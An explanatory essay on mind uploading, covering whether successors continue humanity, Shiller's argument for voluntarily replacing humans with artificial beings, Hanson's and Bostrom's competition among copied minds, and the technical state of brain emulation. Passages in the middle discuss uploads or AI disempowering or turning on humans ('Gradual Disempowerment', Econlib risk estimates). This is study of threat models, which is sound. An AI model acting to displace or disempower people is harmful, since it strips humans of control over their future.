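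Studies of mind uploading have mostly asked ordinary people whether they approve of it, not whether they think anyone would survive it. In a 2023 survey of 1,007 people, the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found less approval among people who believed in an afterlife. In their earlier studies of 952 people, published in 2018, those who felt sexual disgust easily or cared strongly about purity condemned uploading more. Those who feared death or knew a lot of science fiction condemned it less. Perhaps reading about uploads makes the idea less disturbing, or people who already like the idea seek out the stories.

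## Whether humanity continues through its successors

People who condemn mind uploading may fear for humanity as well as for the person being uploaded. If enough people upload, or enough parents edit the genes of their embryos, eventually nobody may be left who is much like a present-day human. Whether humanity would then have ended depends on what has to continue for humanity to survive.

People differ over what makes a successor a continuation of humanity, and a successor can meet one requirement but fail another. The most familiar view requires biological descent, so humanity lasts as long as people have descendants. Others would look for cultural inheritance, meaning that successors use our languages, build on our science and tell our stories. Others may care mainly about values and accept any successor that loves and enjoys roughly what humans do. For some people, humanity's future is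 worth little unless people alive today are in it.

| Successor | Biological descent | Cultural inheritance | Shared values | Surviving individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants with edited genes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No more than now |
| Uploads of present people | No | Yes | At first | Disputed |
| AI that people design and bring up | No | Yes | If the design works | No |
| Unconscious programs that grew out of uploads | No | In part | No | No |
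| A few people who refuse every change | Yes | In part | Yes | Until they die |

Lineage continuity, an unbroken line of descent or succession from present humans, holds in every row. It can't be all that people hope for, since it holds even if nobody conscious is left. According to *'Humanity'*, whether we should prevent human extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity", which depends on what we value about humans. If so, defining "humanity" won't settle whether a successor is good enough.

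### A species that changes without splitting

Biologists disagree about whether a species ends when its whole population evolves into a different form. Palaeontologists often divide a single line of fossils into successive species once the later ones look different enough, so a species can end without its line dying out. The German entomologist Willi Hennig, who founded the modern method of classifying organisms by descent, thought that a species lasts until its line splits, however much it changes.

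Darwin might have thought the dispute was mostly about words. *Mystery of Mysteries* (2019) quotes a manuscript in which he sees "no essential, only an arbitrary difference" between a species and a variety. If no sharp line separates a species from a variety at one time, none is likely to separate a species from its own later form.

Suppose that for a thousand years, or about forty generations, parents choose genetic edits that make their children slightly cleverer and longer-lived than themselves, and everyone's descendants go on having children together. The last generation is posthuman, but no individual ever became posthuman, because each person was born with the capacities they have. Under Hennig's rule, the last generation is still *Homo sapiens* because the population never split into separate lineages. A palaeontologist who agreed about every gene and every birth might still give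 them a new species name.

This path avoids most of the puzzles about personal survival because it doesn't turn an existing adult into something else. An edited embryo may grow into the same child who would have existed without the edit, while parents who pick a different embryo get a different child. Parents can make either choice without wanting to change the species. Mother Jones (2026) describes advertisements in the New York subway that urge riders to "Have your best baby", an appeal to what parents want for one child.

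The result is different if the line splits. Geneticists might give some children an extra chromosome that prevents them from reproducing with anyone who lacks it. Under Hennig's rule, the old species ends at the split and two new ones begin, even if one branch hasn't changed. A villager whose family had always refused gene editing would then belong to a new species because of what geneticists did elsewhere. The closest-continuer theory has a similar problem, since it makes a person's survival depend partly on what happens elsewhere, but the villager could accept a change of species more easily than ceasing to exist. Many biologists would let the unchanged branch keep the old species name.

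Novelists have paid more attention to how humans and their successors would get along. In Metanexus' *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, Hayles discusses Nancy Kress's "Beggars in Spain", in which a millionaire pays for a daughter who doesn't need to sleep. His wife unexpectedly has twins, only one of whom carries the change. The Sleepless have a third more waking time, learn faster and turn out to live for centuries. Ordinary people come to resent them, and some of the Sleepless want to withdraw and form their own society. In Greg Bear's *Darwin's Radio*, a virus alters unborn children, and one couple proposes the name *Homo sapiens novus* for their daughter's kind. They love her as any parents might, but their society hunts the family.

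### Moravec's children and Shiller's replacements

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did not require humanity's successors to be its biological descendants. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he expected intelligent machines to take over from humans, and he welcomed them as offspring. One of his reasons, in a passage on the quotations site organism.earth, is that people's genes usually survive in their children and relatives, but much of what they have learned dies with them. Machines could carry on what people have learned without carrying their genes. The reviewer Rasmus quotes Moravec as predicting "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" future.

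Moravec later wrote in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that humanity would have "produced a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. The difference matters greatly to a person facing the change, who might hope to live on by transforming themselves, whereas a worthy successor could arrive after everyone alive today had died. Hayles also doubts that people would love such successors as they love their children, because parental feeling evolved alongside biological reproduction.

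Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that people should eventually arrange their own extinction to make room for artificial beings. His argument runs as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important trait that natural minds have, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst features, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
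3. We should make later generations' lives much better if it costs us relatively little, even when this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could live better lives with them than humans do.

Shiller supports the third step with a more familiar principle. Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to our decision. Since our choices affect who will be born, we are often choosing between a happier population and a less happy one, rather than making particular future people better or worse off. If it is wrong to choose the less happy population for our own convenience, Shiller sees no good reason why we shouldn't make a modest sacrifice to get the happier one.

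He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He would even accept small human communities for the sake of diversity. He answers the objection that hardship gives life depth by saying that designers could include exactly as much hardship as is good for people, whereas evolution is unlikely to have produced the right amount.

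Someone who thinks the survival of present people is what counts may have little objection to a plan under which nobody dies early, but they can ask why the resources shouldn't go to curing ageing instead. Shiller answers that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing human ones. That may be true of lives in general, but it doesn't answer a particular woman of 70 who wants another century. If doctors could give it to her, going without wouldn't be a small sacrifice, and the third step wouldn't apply.

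Other opponents hold that human life matters as such. Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species. He imagined fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and suggested that a human who agreed to help them would have forgotten which side they were on. G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, rather than replace them whenever something slightly better comes along. Shiller compares attachment to our species to bias in favour of our own race or sex. The comparison works against someone who would mistreat artificial beings, but it is weaker against Cohen, whose view doesn't rank humans above anyone and gives a similar reason to preserve an artificial society once it exists.

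Shiller accepts that doubts about machine consciousness are reasonable but says they don't change the moral question. They do affect the decision to replace humanity, though, because extinction can't be undone. Suppose that artificial lives would be twice as good as human ones if the machines were conscious, and worthless if they weren't. Even on a simple expected-value calculation, replacement is better only if the machines are more likely than not to be conscious. Keeping a large human population would guard against leaving nobody conscious if the machines weren't.

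*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides views of human extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad, so these views provide no objection to Shiller's painless version. On further-loss views, what would be missing afterwards also matters, so their defenders have to ask whether the successors would supply it. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we no longer existed. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, takes a more favourable view of the successors without calling for human extinction. He argues that our own lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after us, and that artificial offspring could help to provide them.

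### How copying selects values

Shiller assumes that people will choose their successors' traits, but Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson describe how competition could produce traits that nobody chose. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) starts with an upload who works as a contract lawyer. A copy of her would be a trained lawyer from the start, with no childhood to pay for. She might agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it had to borrow money to buy its own hardware.

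Many uploads would refuse such an offer, but a few willing ones are enough to

push the wage for contract lawyers close to the lowest they would accept, because they keep making copies. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs. Each copy also inherits its original's attitudes almost exactly, including the willingness to copy, whereas human children often disagree with their parents. After many rounds of copying, most uploads are copies of the few who were willing to live that way, so the typical upload's values have changed even if no individual has changed their mind.

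Suppose a million uploads refuse to copy themselves, while one makes a copy every year and each of its copies does the same.

| Years | Copies, including the original | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 99.9% |

The willing upload's family doubles every year, so it is a negligible share of the population for the first ten years but a majority after twenty. If the million refusers instead doubled their numbers every two years, the family would overtake them after about forty years. A human population that doubled every 25 years would need five centuries for twenty doublings.

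Copies need hardware, so no family of uploads can keep doubling for ever, and Hanson expects uploads who copy themselves out of vanity to lose to those who copy only when it pays. He also expects selection for a relaxed attitude to deletion. Uploads who think that ending an hour-old copy is a death will turn down profitable work, while those who compare it to forgetting a drunken party will accept the work and multiply. In a few generations nearly everyone might agree that deletion is harmless, but their agreement would not be evidence that it is.

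Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society that might result. Wages fall to within about four times the cost of running an upload, and most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of the copies of one person. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a clan may have billions or even trillions of members. A typical upload works perhaps twelve hours of its subjective day. Most are temporary copies that finish a short task and then end. Hanson thinks most of them would be glad to exist, and he asks readers, before they disown their descendants, to see this world as its inhabitants would.

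Bostrom (2004) describes two worse outcomes in *The Future of Human Evolution*. In one, uploads are conscious but do nothing except repetitive work, because time spent on music, jokes or friendship puts them behind their competitors. In the other, uploads save money by hiring specialised programs for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for deciding what to do with their lives. An upload who insists on doing these things personally loses business to those who don't. Eventually there may be great wealth and no conscious being to enjoy it. Ngo's protagonist took similar steps when he let his meta-self attend meetings, but he had no competitors forcing him to continue.

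Neither Bostrom nor Hanson shows that selection must end this way. Human-like minds might be the most efficient kind, as Bostrom admits, and variety might be useful in creative work. But Bostrom's argument requires only that nothing guarantees a good result. Evolution produced love and curiosity when they helped our ancestors reproduce, and it could remove them if they no longer help.

### Limits, property and a world authority

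The obvious response is to limit copying. If each upload may make only one copy in its life, a family gains one member a year instead of doubling, so one upload becomes 21 after twenty years. But such a limit would be hard to enforce. If a family illegally doubles every year and inspectors then remove 40% of its members, it still grows by a fifth each year and passes a million in 76 years. To make it shrink, inspectors would have to remove more than half of the family every year. Hanson thinks such limits would require strong global coordination and surveillance, which would be hard to manage because a country that allowed copying would get the workers.

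He would rather tax uploads than ban them, and he expects most humans to do well without either. People who own shares and land could get richer as total wealth grows, even after their wages disappear, while their descendants become a "rich but marginalized lineage". A post at Econlib (2016) presents the same prospect as pleasant, on the grounds that uploads would dominate humans no more than workers dominate shareholders.

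Much then depends on whether uploads keep respecting human property. Hanson compares humans to today's retired people, whom workers rarely rob or kill. But workers benefit from rules that protect the retired because they expect to retire themselves, while no upload expects to become a biological human.

Another post at Econlib (2016) adds that uploads who live through years in a single day would go through many generations while a human grows old. At a thousand times human speed, thirty years contain a thousand upload generations of thirty years each. If each generation has a 0.1% chance of turning on the humans, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With a risk of 0.01%, it is still almost 10%. These figures assume that the risk stays constant, but good institutions might reduce it over time. Hanson's own remedy, in his 1994 article, is to let uploads live and work among ordinary people,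 because violence is more common between groups that live apart. At a thousand times human speed, however, a minute's chat with a human would last nearly 17 hours for an upload.

Bostrom gives two further reasons why property rights may not be enough. Owners' values may drift over a very long time, and even if every owner wants conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to pay for them. He therefore proposes taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that still enjoy things for their own sake. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, could control evolution. This might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a dictatorship.

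A singleton would solve the problem of competition by removing the competitors, but it would also leave no one able to correct it. If it subsidised the wrong kind of mind, or protected a narrow idea of what is human, no rival society would be there to show a better way. Bostrom stresses that a singleton could be minimal and leave room for experiments, and he doesn't claim that we should start building one now.

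### Whether anyone can stay human

A person could decline all of this, and *Staying Behind* (Liu, 2020), a story first published in 2011, shows what that might involve. Uploading destroys the brain, and so many people have chosen it that cities are in ruins. The narrator lives in a fenced town in Massachusetts and calls the uploads "the dead". His high school has twelve students. He has replaced every part of his old computer, some of them several times, and is sure it is the same computer, but he won't accept that a person could survive a change of hardware.

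The narrator's mother wanted to die a natural death, but his father had her uploaded while she was barely conscious. She later wrote, "I was wrong," which her son took for propaganda. Her approval is hard to assess, as it is with any upgrade that might alter the person judging it, and it doesn't make the upload voluntary. Years later, the narrator's teenage daughter Lucy slips away from a school dance to join the uploads, and he follows her with a gun. She tells him that it is her choice and not his, almost repeating what he had shouted at his father, and by morning she has gone.

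Strange Horizons criticises the narrator for prizing free will while never treating Lucy's decision as a real one. His wife Carol objects on more practical grounds, saying that their life is a re-enactment that will collapse when the last aspirin runs out, and that she doesn't want Lucy's children to live by picking through rubbish. He can choose to stay human, but he would have to do so without doctors, spare parts or neighbours. One reader expected at least some uploads to make life comfortable for those left behind, out of duty or as a hobby, but in the story they offer only transport.

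The uploads also answer his claim that they have no future, because they have learned to make children. Liu calls the story a prequel to "Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer", whose heroine Renée has eight parents. Each parent contributed some of the algorithms that make up her mind, and one was born with a body and later uploaded. Renée has lineage continuity, though she has never had a body.

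Communities that refuse change can last if they keep enough of their children. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate, seven of every nine children could leave and the community would stay the same size. Liu's town has few children, so each departure threatens the community.

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) presents a harsher version. Its most advanced posthumans, called the Vile Offspring, grow out of uploaded minds and automated companies. They dismantle the inner planets to build computers, and their economy is so complex that a person could take part only by giving up ordinary human consciousness. The people who refuse become refugees in floating cities on Saturn, and some decide to leave the solar system. Many of these refugees have already copied themselves or spent time as uploads,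 so for them "staying human" means staying roughly as they are.

This kind of loss can happen without anyone intending harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies depends less on its citizens' goodwill, as some oil-rich states do now. Companies can then press for laws that favor automation, and each change makes the others easier. People might keep all their formal rights and still be unable to buy land or win a dispute over its use.

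Critics reply that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see this coming, and that they would still have property and votes, which they could instruct their AI systems to defend. This is a strong objection to the idea that people would gradually lose power without noticing. It is weaker if people notice but can't prevent the loss by acting alone. An adviser could correctly tell each shop owner that automation will leave everyone with less influence, and also that the shop will close by spring if its rivals automate first.

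## How far the technology has come

At the end of 2026, Ngo's protagonist could buy the glasses and the AI assistant, but most of his later upgrades don't exist.

| Step in the stories | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI assistant that models its user | On sale, but imitations of particular people are rough |
| Reading thoughts | Implants turn attempted speech and movement into words and commands for a few patients |
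| Writing memories into a brain | Not possible, but implants can produce simple sensations |
| Replacing neurons with chips | Not possible, but engineers have imitated single neurons in silicon |
| Mapping a whole brain | Done for worms and flies, and for about a cubic millimetre of human brain |
| Running an emulation | Partial models of worms, fish larvae and flies |
| Merging two minds | Not possible beyond sending simple signals between brains |

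### What an emulation needs

In 2008 Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for emulating whole brains, an idea that was then largely theoretical. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review what has happened since. They divide the work into three parts:

- **A wiring map.** Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
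- **Recordings of activity.** The map shows which neurons are connected but not how each one responds to its inputs. To learn that, researchers have to record living neurons, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active.
- **A model.** Each neuron becomes a set of equations with adjustable values. Engineers set the connections from the map and adjust the other values until the model neurons fire as the real ones did. They then test the model on activity it wasn't fitted to, and connect it to a real or virtual body to see how it behaves.

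Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causes. They call a model that only matches the behaviour a simulation, and their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, the language model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

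Work on the three parts has advanced unevenly:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole nervous system | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | About a million |
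| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, with 16,000 neurons | Tiny samples from patients |

### The price of a map

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and correcting the software's tracing of one costs about $1,000. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, calculates that for a whole-brain map to cost about $1 billion, the price per neuron must fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

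Between 1986 and 2024 the cost per neuron halved about every five years. At that pace, it would take about 70 more years to fall from $100 to one cent. But a single invention can lower the cost faster. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER, released in 2025, cuts the human work of correction about eightyfold. If correction were the only cost, that would equal more than 30 years of progress at the old rate. Other researchers swell brain tissue to as much as twenty times its size, which makes the connections visible under ordinary light microscopes. Some instead give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, so that software is less likely to confuse it with its neighbours.

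These methods have quickly lowered estimates of the time and money needed. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that manual corrections alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now sees a path to doing it in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. He expects a first human map to cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

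### Why data is the bottleneck

Technicians have to record a living brain while it is working, whereas they can take years to photograph a dead one. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, nobody had recorded even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best mouse recordings follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that following every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human, which are 700 and 860,000 times the rate of the best mouse recordings. Recording also requires opening the skull and, for the optical methods, usually altering the neurons' genes.

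Computers are much closer to being good enough. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, far more than a worm has, and researchers have had the worm's wiring map since 1986. But they still have no convincing emulation of a worm, because nobody knows the right values to put into the equations. Researchers struggle to record even 300 neurons while the worm bends and thrashes.

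An experiment at Fudan University in China shows the same problem at human scale. In 2024 researchers there used about 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The researchers had no wiring map, so they guessed the connections from a magnetic resonance scan of one team member's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of connections. The model therefore had almost none of the detail that would make it a model of him in particular.

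Schons estimates that a model of the human brain made of simple neurons would need about 20,000 current processors, which would spend most of their time moving data. A more detailed model would need more, and nobody yet knows how much detail is necessary. Electron microscopes show the shape of a connection between neurons but little about its chemistry. If hormones, supporting cells or hundreds of proteins turn out to affect behaviour, researchers will have to measure those too.

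### The Eon Systems fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the American startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked around, groomed itself and fed, while dots representing its brain activity flashed beside it. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduces his announcement. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The posts reached millions of people.

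Eon had joined together several models that other researchers had already published. The brain came from a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which used the wiring map of a female fly and a very simple equation for each neuron. In that earlier work, simulated sugar on the taste neurons had activated the neurons that make a fly feed. The body was NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly that other researchers had built from scans of real anatomy and that already had controllers for walking and grooming. Eon ran the two in a loop:

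1. Something happens to the virtual body, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, and this activates sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 thousandths of a second.
3. Software reads a few hand-picked neurons and translates their activity into a command such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".
4. The body's own controllers carry out the command, which changes what the fly senses next.

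In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into movements of its six legs. Eon's fly had no model of the nerve cord, and its brain didn't learn because the connections were fixed. The flashing dots mostly showed a separate model of the visual system, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, which had little influence on what the fly did.

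Eon Systems' technical post of 10 March, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), made much more careful claims than the announcement. It described the fly as a work in progress and the visual activity as "somewhat decorative". It compared the chosen neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let a driver control the car without simulating its engine.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, still objected to the word "upload". The foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body that can already walk can make almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, look like fly behaviour. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth called the video misleading. He is hardly hostile to uploading, since he founded a prize for preserving brains well enough that someone might one day revive or scan them.

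Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. By that standard, Shiu's model would already have been a partial upload two years earlier, which makes the word "upload" much less informative. Others had already used the word loosely. Sebastian Seung, a leader of the project that produced the female fly's wiring map, told The New York Times (2024) that uploading, at least for a fly, was "becoming mainstream science".

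The critics are right about the video. Eon could have tested its claim by replacing the brain model with a few fixed rules, such as "if there is dust, groom", and seeing whether the fly behaved differently. Carboncopies proposes stricter tests, including whether the neurons that track a real fly's heading show the same activity in the model, and whether the model has the memories of a particular fly. Eon's fly had no such memories, so even a wide psychological theorist would have no reason to think that the fly whose brain was sliced had survived.

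### A map from the eyes to the legs

Six months after Eon's video, *Cell* published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), which maps the wiring of one male fly's brain and nerve cord. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, which makes it the largest map of a whole brain so far. It is also the first to join a fly's brain and nerve cord through an intact neck, so researchers can trace a signal from the eyes to the legs of a single animal.

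Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes an earlier map of a fly's entire nervous system. The researchers who made it concluded that local circuits control much of walking and flying, with less central command than neuroscientists had assumed. If they are right, Eon's model, which stops at the neck, leaves out much of what controls a fly's walking.

Even the new map is incomplete in some respects. The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) reports that only about 40% of connections had an identified neuron at both ends. Many of the rest involve fragments too small to trace back to a cell. These gaps may not matter for studying how flies in general court or fight, but they might worry a person who hoped to survive through such a map.

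The team spent about 44 person-years correcting the map. At the same effort per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take almost 23 million person-years. Even if the effort fell eightyfold, it would take more than 280,000 person-years.

Januszewski and Jain (2026) point out in *A connectomics milestone* that maps of both sexes let researchers begin to study differences between individuals. Just under 5% of the male fly's brain neurons exist only in males or have a different form in females. Researchers need to understand individual differences before they can upload a particular animal, since a map of only what all flies share would omit whatever one fly had learned. Google and its partners have also released a preliminary data set that combines brain activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva, which is the kind of data an emulation most needs.

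### Preserving a brain until someone can scan it

People who expect to die before scanning is possible can have their brains preserved. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* traces the idea to Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who argued in 1964 that doctors could freeze people and revive them later. Scientists had already frozen and revived single cells, and Ettinger thought doing the same with whole bodies was largely a matter of scale. But ice damages tissue, and enough antifreeze to prevent ice can shrink a brain so much that its connections are hard to trace.

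To deal with the shrinkage, Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy first pumped in a chemical fixative that locks the brain's proteins in place, then added antifreeze and cooled the brain. Shermer reports in *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* that they won a prize in 2016 for preserving a rabbit brain this way. McIntyre later founded the company Nectome. In *Less Dead*, the company says it can now preserve a whole human body, including every synapse, in enough detail to keep long-term memories, and that the preserved body will last for hundreds of years in the cold.

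Researchers can check under a microscope whether the synapses are intact. The claim about memories also depends on current theories of how brains store them, and Nectome hasn't revived anyone to test it. Fixation stops every cell from working, so warming the patient would not revive them. A future doctor would have to repair the brain molecule by molecule or scan it and build a copy. Someone who thinks being scanned and copied is death should value preservation only if they expect the repair to become possible. A strict biological theorist might still ask whether the repaired animal was the one that died.

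### Reading and writing living brains

Ngo's protagonist wears a headset that records single neurons through his skull. Existing devices outside the skull can't do this, because electrodes on the scalp and magnetic resonance scanners pick up the combined activity of very many cells. Implanted electrodes can record single neurons, but usually no more than about 1,000 at a time, or one in every 86 million neurons in a human brain.

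Recording from a small sample of neurons can still be very useful. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who could no longer speak clearly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Using signals from 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, a computer identified the words he was trying to say with about 97% accuracy. The researchers had trained it on sentences they asked him to say. Decoding attempted speech is much easier than detecting the barely noticed thoughts that Ngo's meta-self picks up.

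Ngo's first brain scanner uses ultrasound. Real ultrasound devices can detect the small changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. In rodents they show details less than a tenth of a millimetre across, according to the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. A cube of human cortex a tenth of a millimetre wide contains about 16 neurons. But blood flow takes seconds to respond, while neurons fire in thousandths of a second, and the skull distorts the sound. In 2024 Claire Rabut and colleagues got clear recordings from a man as he played a video game and a guitar, through a transparent window placed in his skull after an injury. Focused ultrasound can also alter brain activity through an intact skull, but it affects a whole patch of tissue, so it can't pick out the cells that store a particular memory.

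Implants write to the brain even more crudely than they read from it. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh gave a paralysed man a robotic arm that sent signals to the touch area of his brain. He could feel when the hand had gripped something, which cut the time he needed to pick up and move objects roughly in half. Writing memories, as Ngo's neural lace does, would be much harder. A memory involves many neurons in different places, and nobody knows how to work out which connections to change to add a new memory.

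The closest work in humans strengthens memories that people are forming for themselves. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded neurons in the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming memories, while epilepsy patients did memory tasks. They then stimulated the same area with patterns based on each patient's successful trials, and the patients' scores for remembering pictures they had seen improved by about a third.

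### Replacing parts

Nobody can yet replace neurons one by one, as Chalmers's robots do. In 2019 a team led by Alain Nogaret at the University of Bath built silicon circuits that closely matched the electrical responses of two kinds of rat neuron. A replacement would also have to fit into the space of a neuron, exchange chemical signals with thousands of neighbours and change as the brain learned, none of which the Bath circuits did.

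The biologist Jean Hébert proposes using living tissue instead. Surgeons would remove small pieces of an ageing neocortex and put in young tissue grown from stem cells, leaving enough time between operations for the new tissue to take over. He and his colleagues have tested grafts in mice. The procedure resembles gradual replacement, except that a graft, unlike Chalmers's robots, starts with no information about the cells it replaces. Any memories in the old piece would disappear unless other parts of the brain also held them. Dave might keep a working brain for centuries but lose much of his psychological connectedness.

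*Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (MIT Technology Review, October 2026) surveys six ways of keeping a mind going. One is to keep the head and replace the body. The neurosurgeon Robert White transplanted a monkey's head in 1970. The animal could move its eyes and mouth, but it couldn't control its new body and lived for only a few hours. Sergio Canavero, an Italian surgeon, wants to try the operation on humans. He co-authored a 2026 paper in which three pigs stood and walked unsteadily after surgeons cut their spinal cords and rejoined them with a sealant. Repairing a cut within one animal's spinal cord is easier than joining the cords of two animals. The spinal rehabilitation specialist Grégoire Courtine said people should "pay zero attention" to Canavero's claims.

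The survey also covers "mindclones", software versions of people that the futurist Martine Rothblatt proposed in a 2014 book. It lists only unconscious mindclones as available. These are the same kind of software as the models trained on people's interviews and messages.

### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons gives an optimistic timetable that depends on success with small brains first.

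| Emulation | Forecast made in 2026 | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish larva | In three to eight years | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s, for about $1 billion | Ten years |
| Human, not a particular person | Late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years |
| A particular person | No date | – |

He adds that the mouse and human projects could easily cost ten times as much. With the longest delay, the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s. His human budget also assumes large savings, since he estimates that a first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment. Even the first row is controversial, because many fly neuroscientists had expected a true fly upload to take decades.

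AI could bring these dates forward. It has already taken over much of the tracing that made wiring maps expensive. It might also learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. Researchers could train such a system on small animals, where they can measure both a neuron's structure and its behavior, then apply it to human brains that they can map but can't fully record. If this worked, it would remove much of the need for the trillions of readings a second. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly little explored.

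He nevertheless doubts that AI will shorten the whole timetable by much, because most of the work involves handling tissue, and AI cannot make the chemicals act faster. A hypothetical 20-year project might be half analysis and half laboratory work. If AI made the analysis ten times faster but did not speed up the laboratory work, the project would still take 11 years. If it also doubled the speed of the laboratory work, the total would fall to six.

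The main uncertainty is therefore how much AI can speed up laboratory work. Chemistry limits how quickly technicians can prepare each brain, but AI-run laboratories with enough robots could process hundreds of fly or fish brains at once. Better planning could also reduce the number of failed experiments. These improvements would help less with human brains, because few people will agree to have electrodes or altered genes put into healthy tissue for research.

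A story in which someone uploads in the 2030s needs both a fast version of Schons's timetable and a way to copy a particular person's brain. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation wouldn't be a copy of any one person. To upload Dave, technicians would also have to capture the connections and chemistry that hold his memories, and filling gaps with measurements from other people would make the result less like him.

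## Judging whether a story of the future is plausible

A timetable like Schons's can show that a story's dates are wrong, but readers usually ask more loosely whether the story is plausible. By "plausible" they may mean that it could happen, that they can see how it would happen, or that they expect it to happen.

### Possible, plausible and probable

A future is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if someone can also give a believable account of how the world would get there, and probable if it is more likely than not. A working emulation of a human brain next week may be possible, since it would break no known law of physics, but it isn't plausible, because nobody has a wiring map to build it from. An emulation by 2050 is plausible, since Schons can describe the steps, but it may not be probable, because he allows for long delays.

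Scenario planners write several futures for a company or government so it can prepare for each. They have long disagreed about whether to give these futures probabilities. The oil company Shell avoided doing so in the 1970s and 1980s, because probabilities have to cover every possible outcome, and planners cannot list outcomes that nobody has imagined. Millett (2009) sets out both positions in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*. Some planners treat all their scenarios as equally likely, while others assign probabilities based on stated assumptions, imagination and expert judgement as well as past trends.

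In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) tentatively propose softening distinctions that the field had accepted for decades. Planners don't agree on what "plausible" means. According to *Understanding "plausibility"*, they treat plausibility as necessary but not sufficient for a good scenario, and they use it both to exclude some scenarios and to help people think about futures they would otherwise ignore. These uses can conflict, because a future that sounds odd today may be one that people need to think about.

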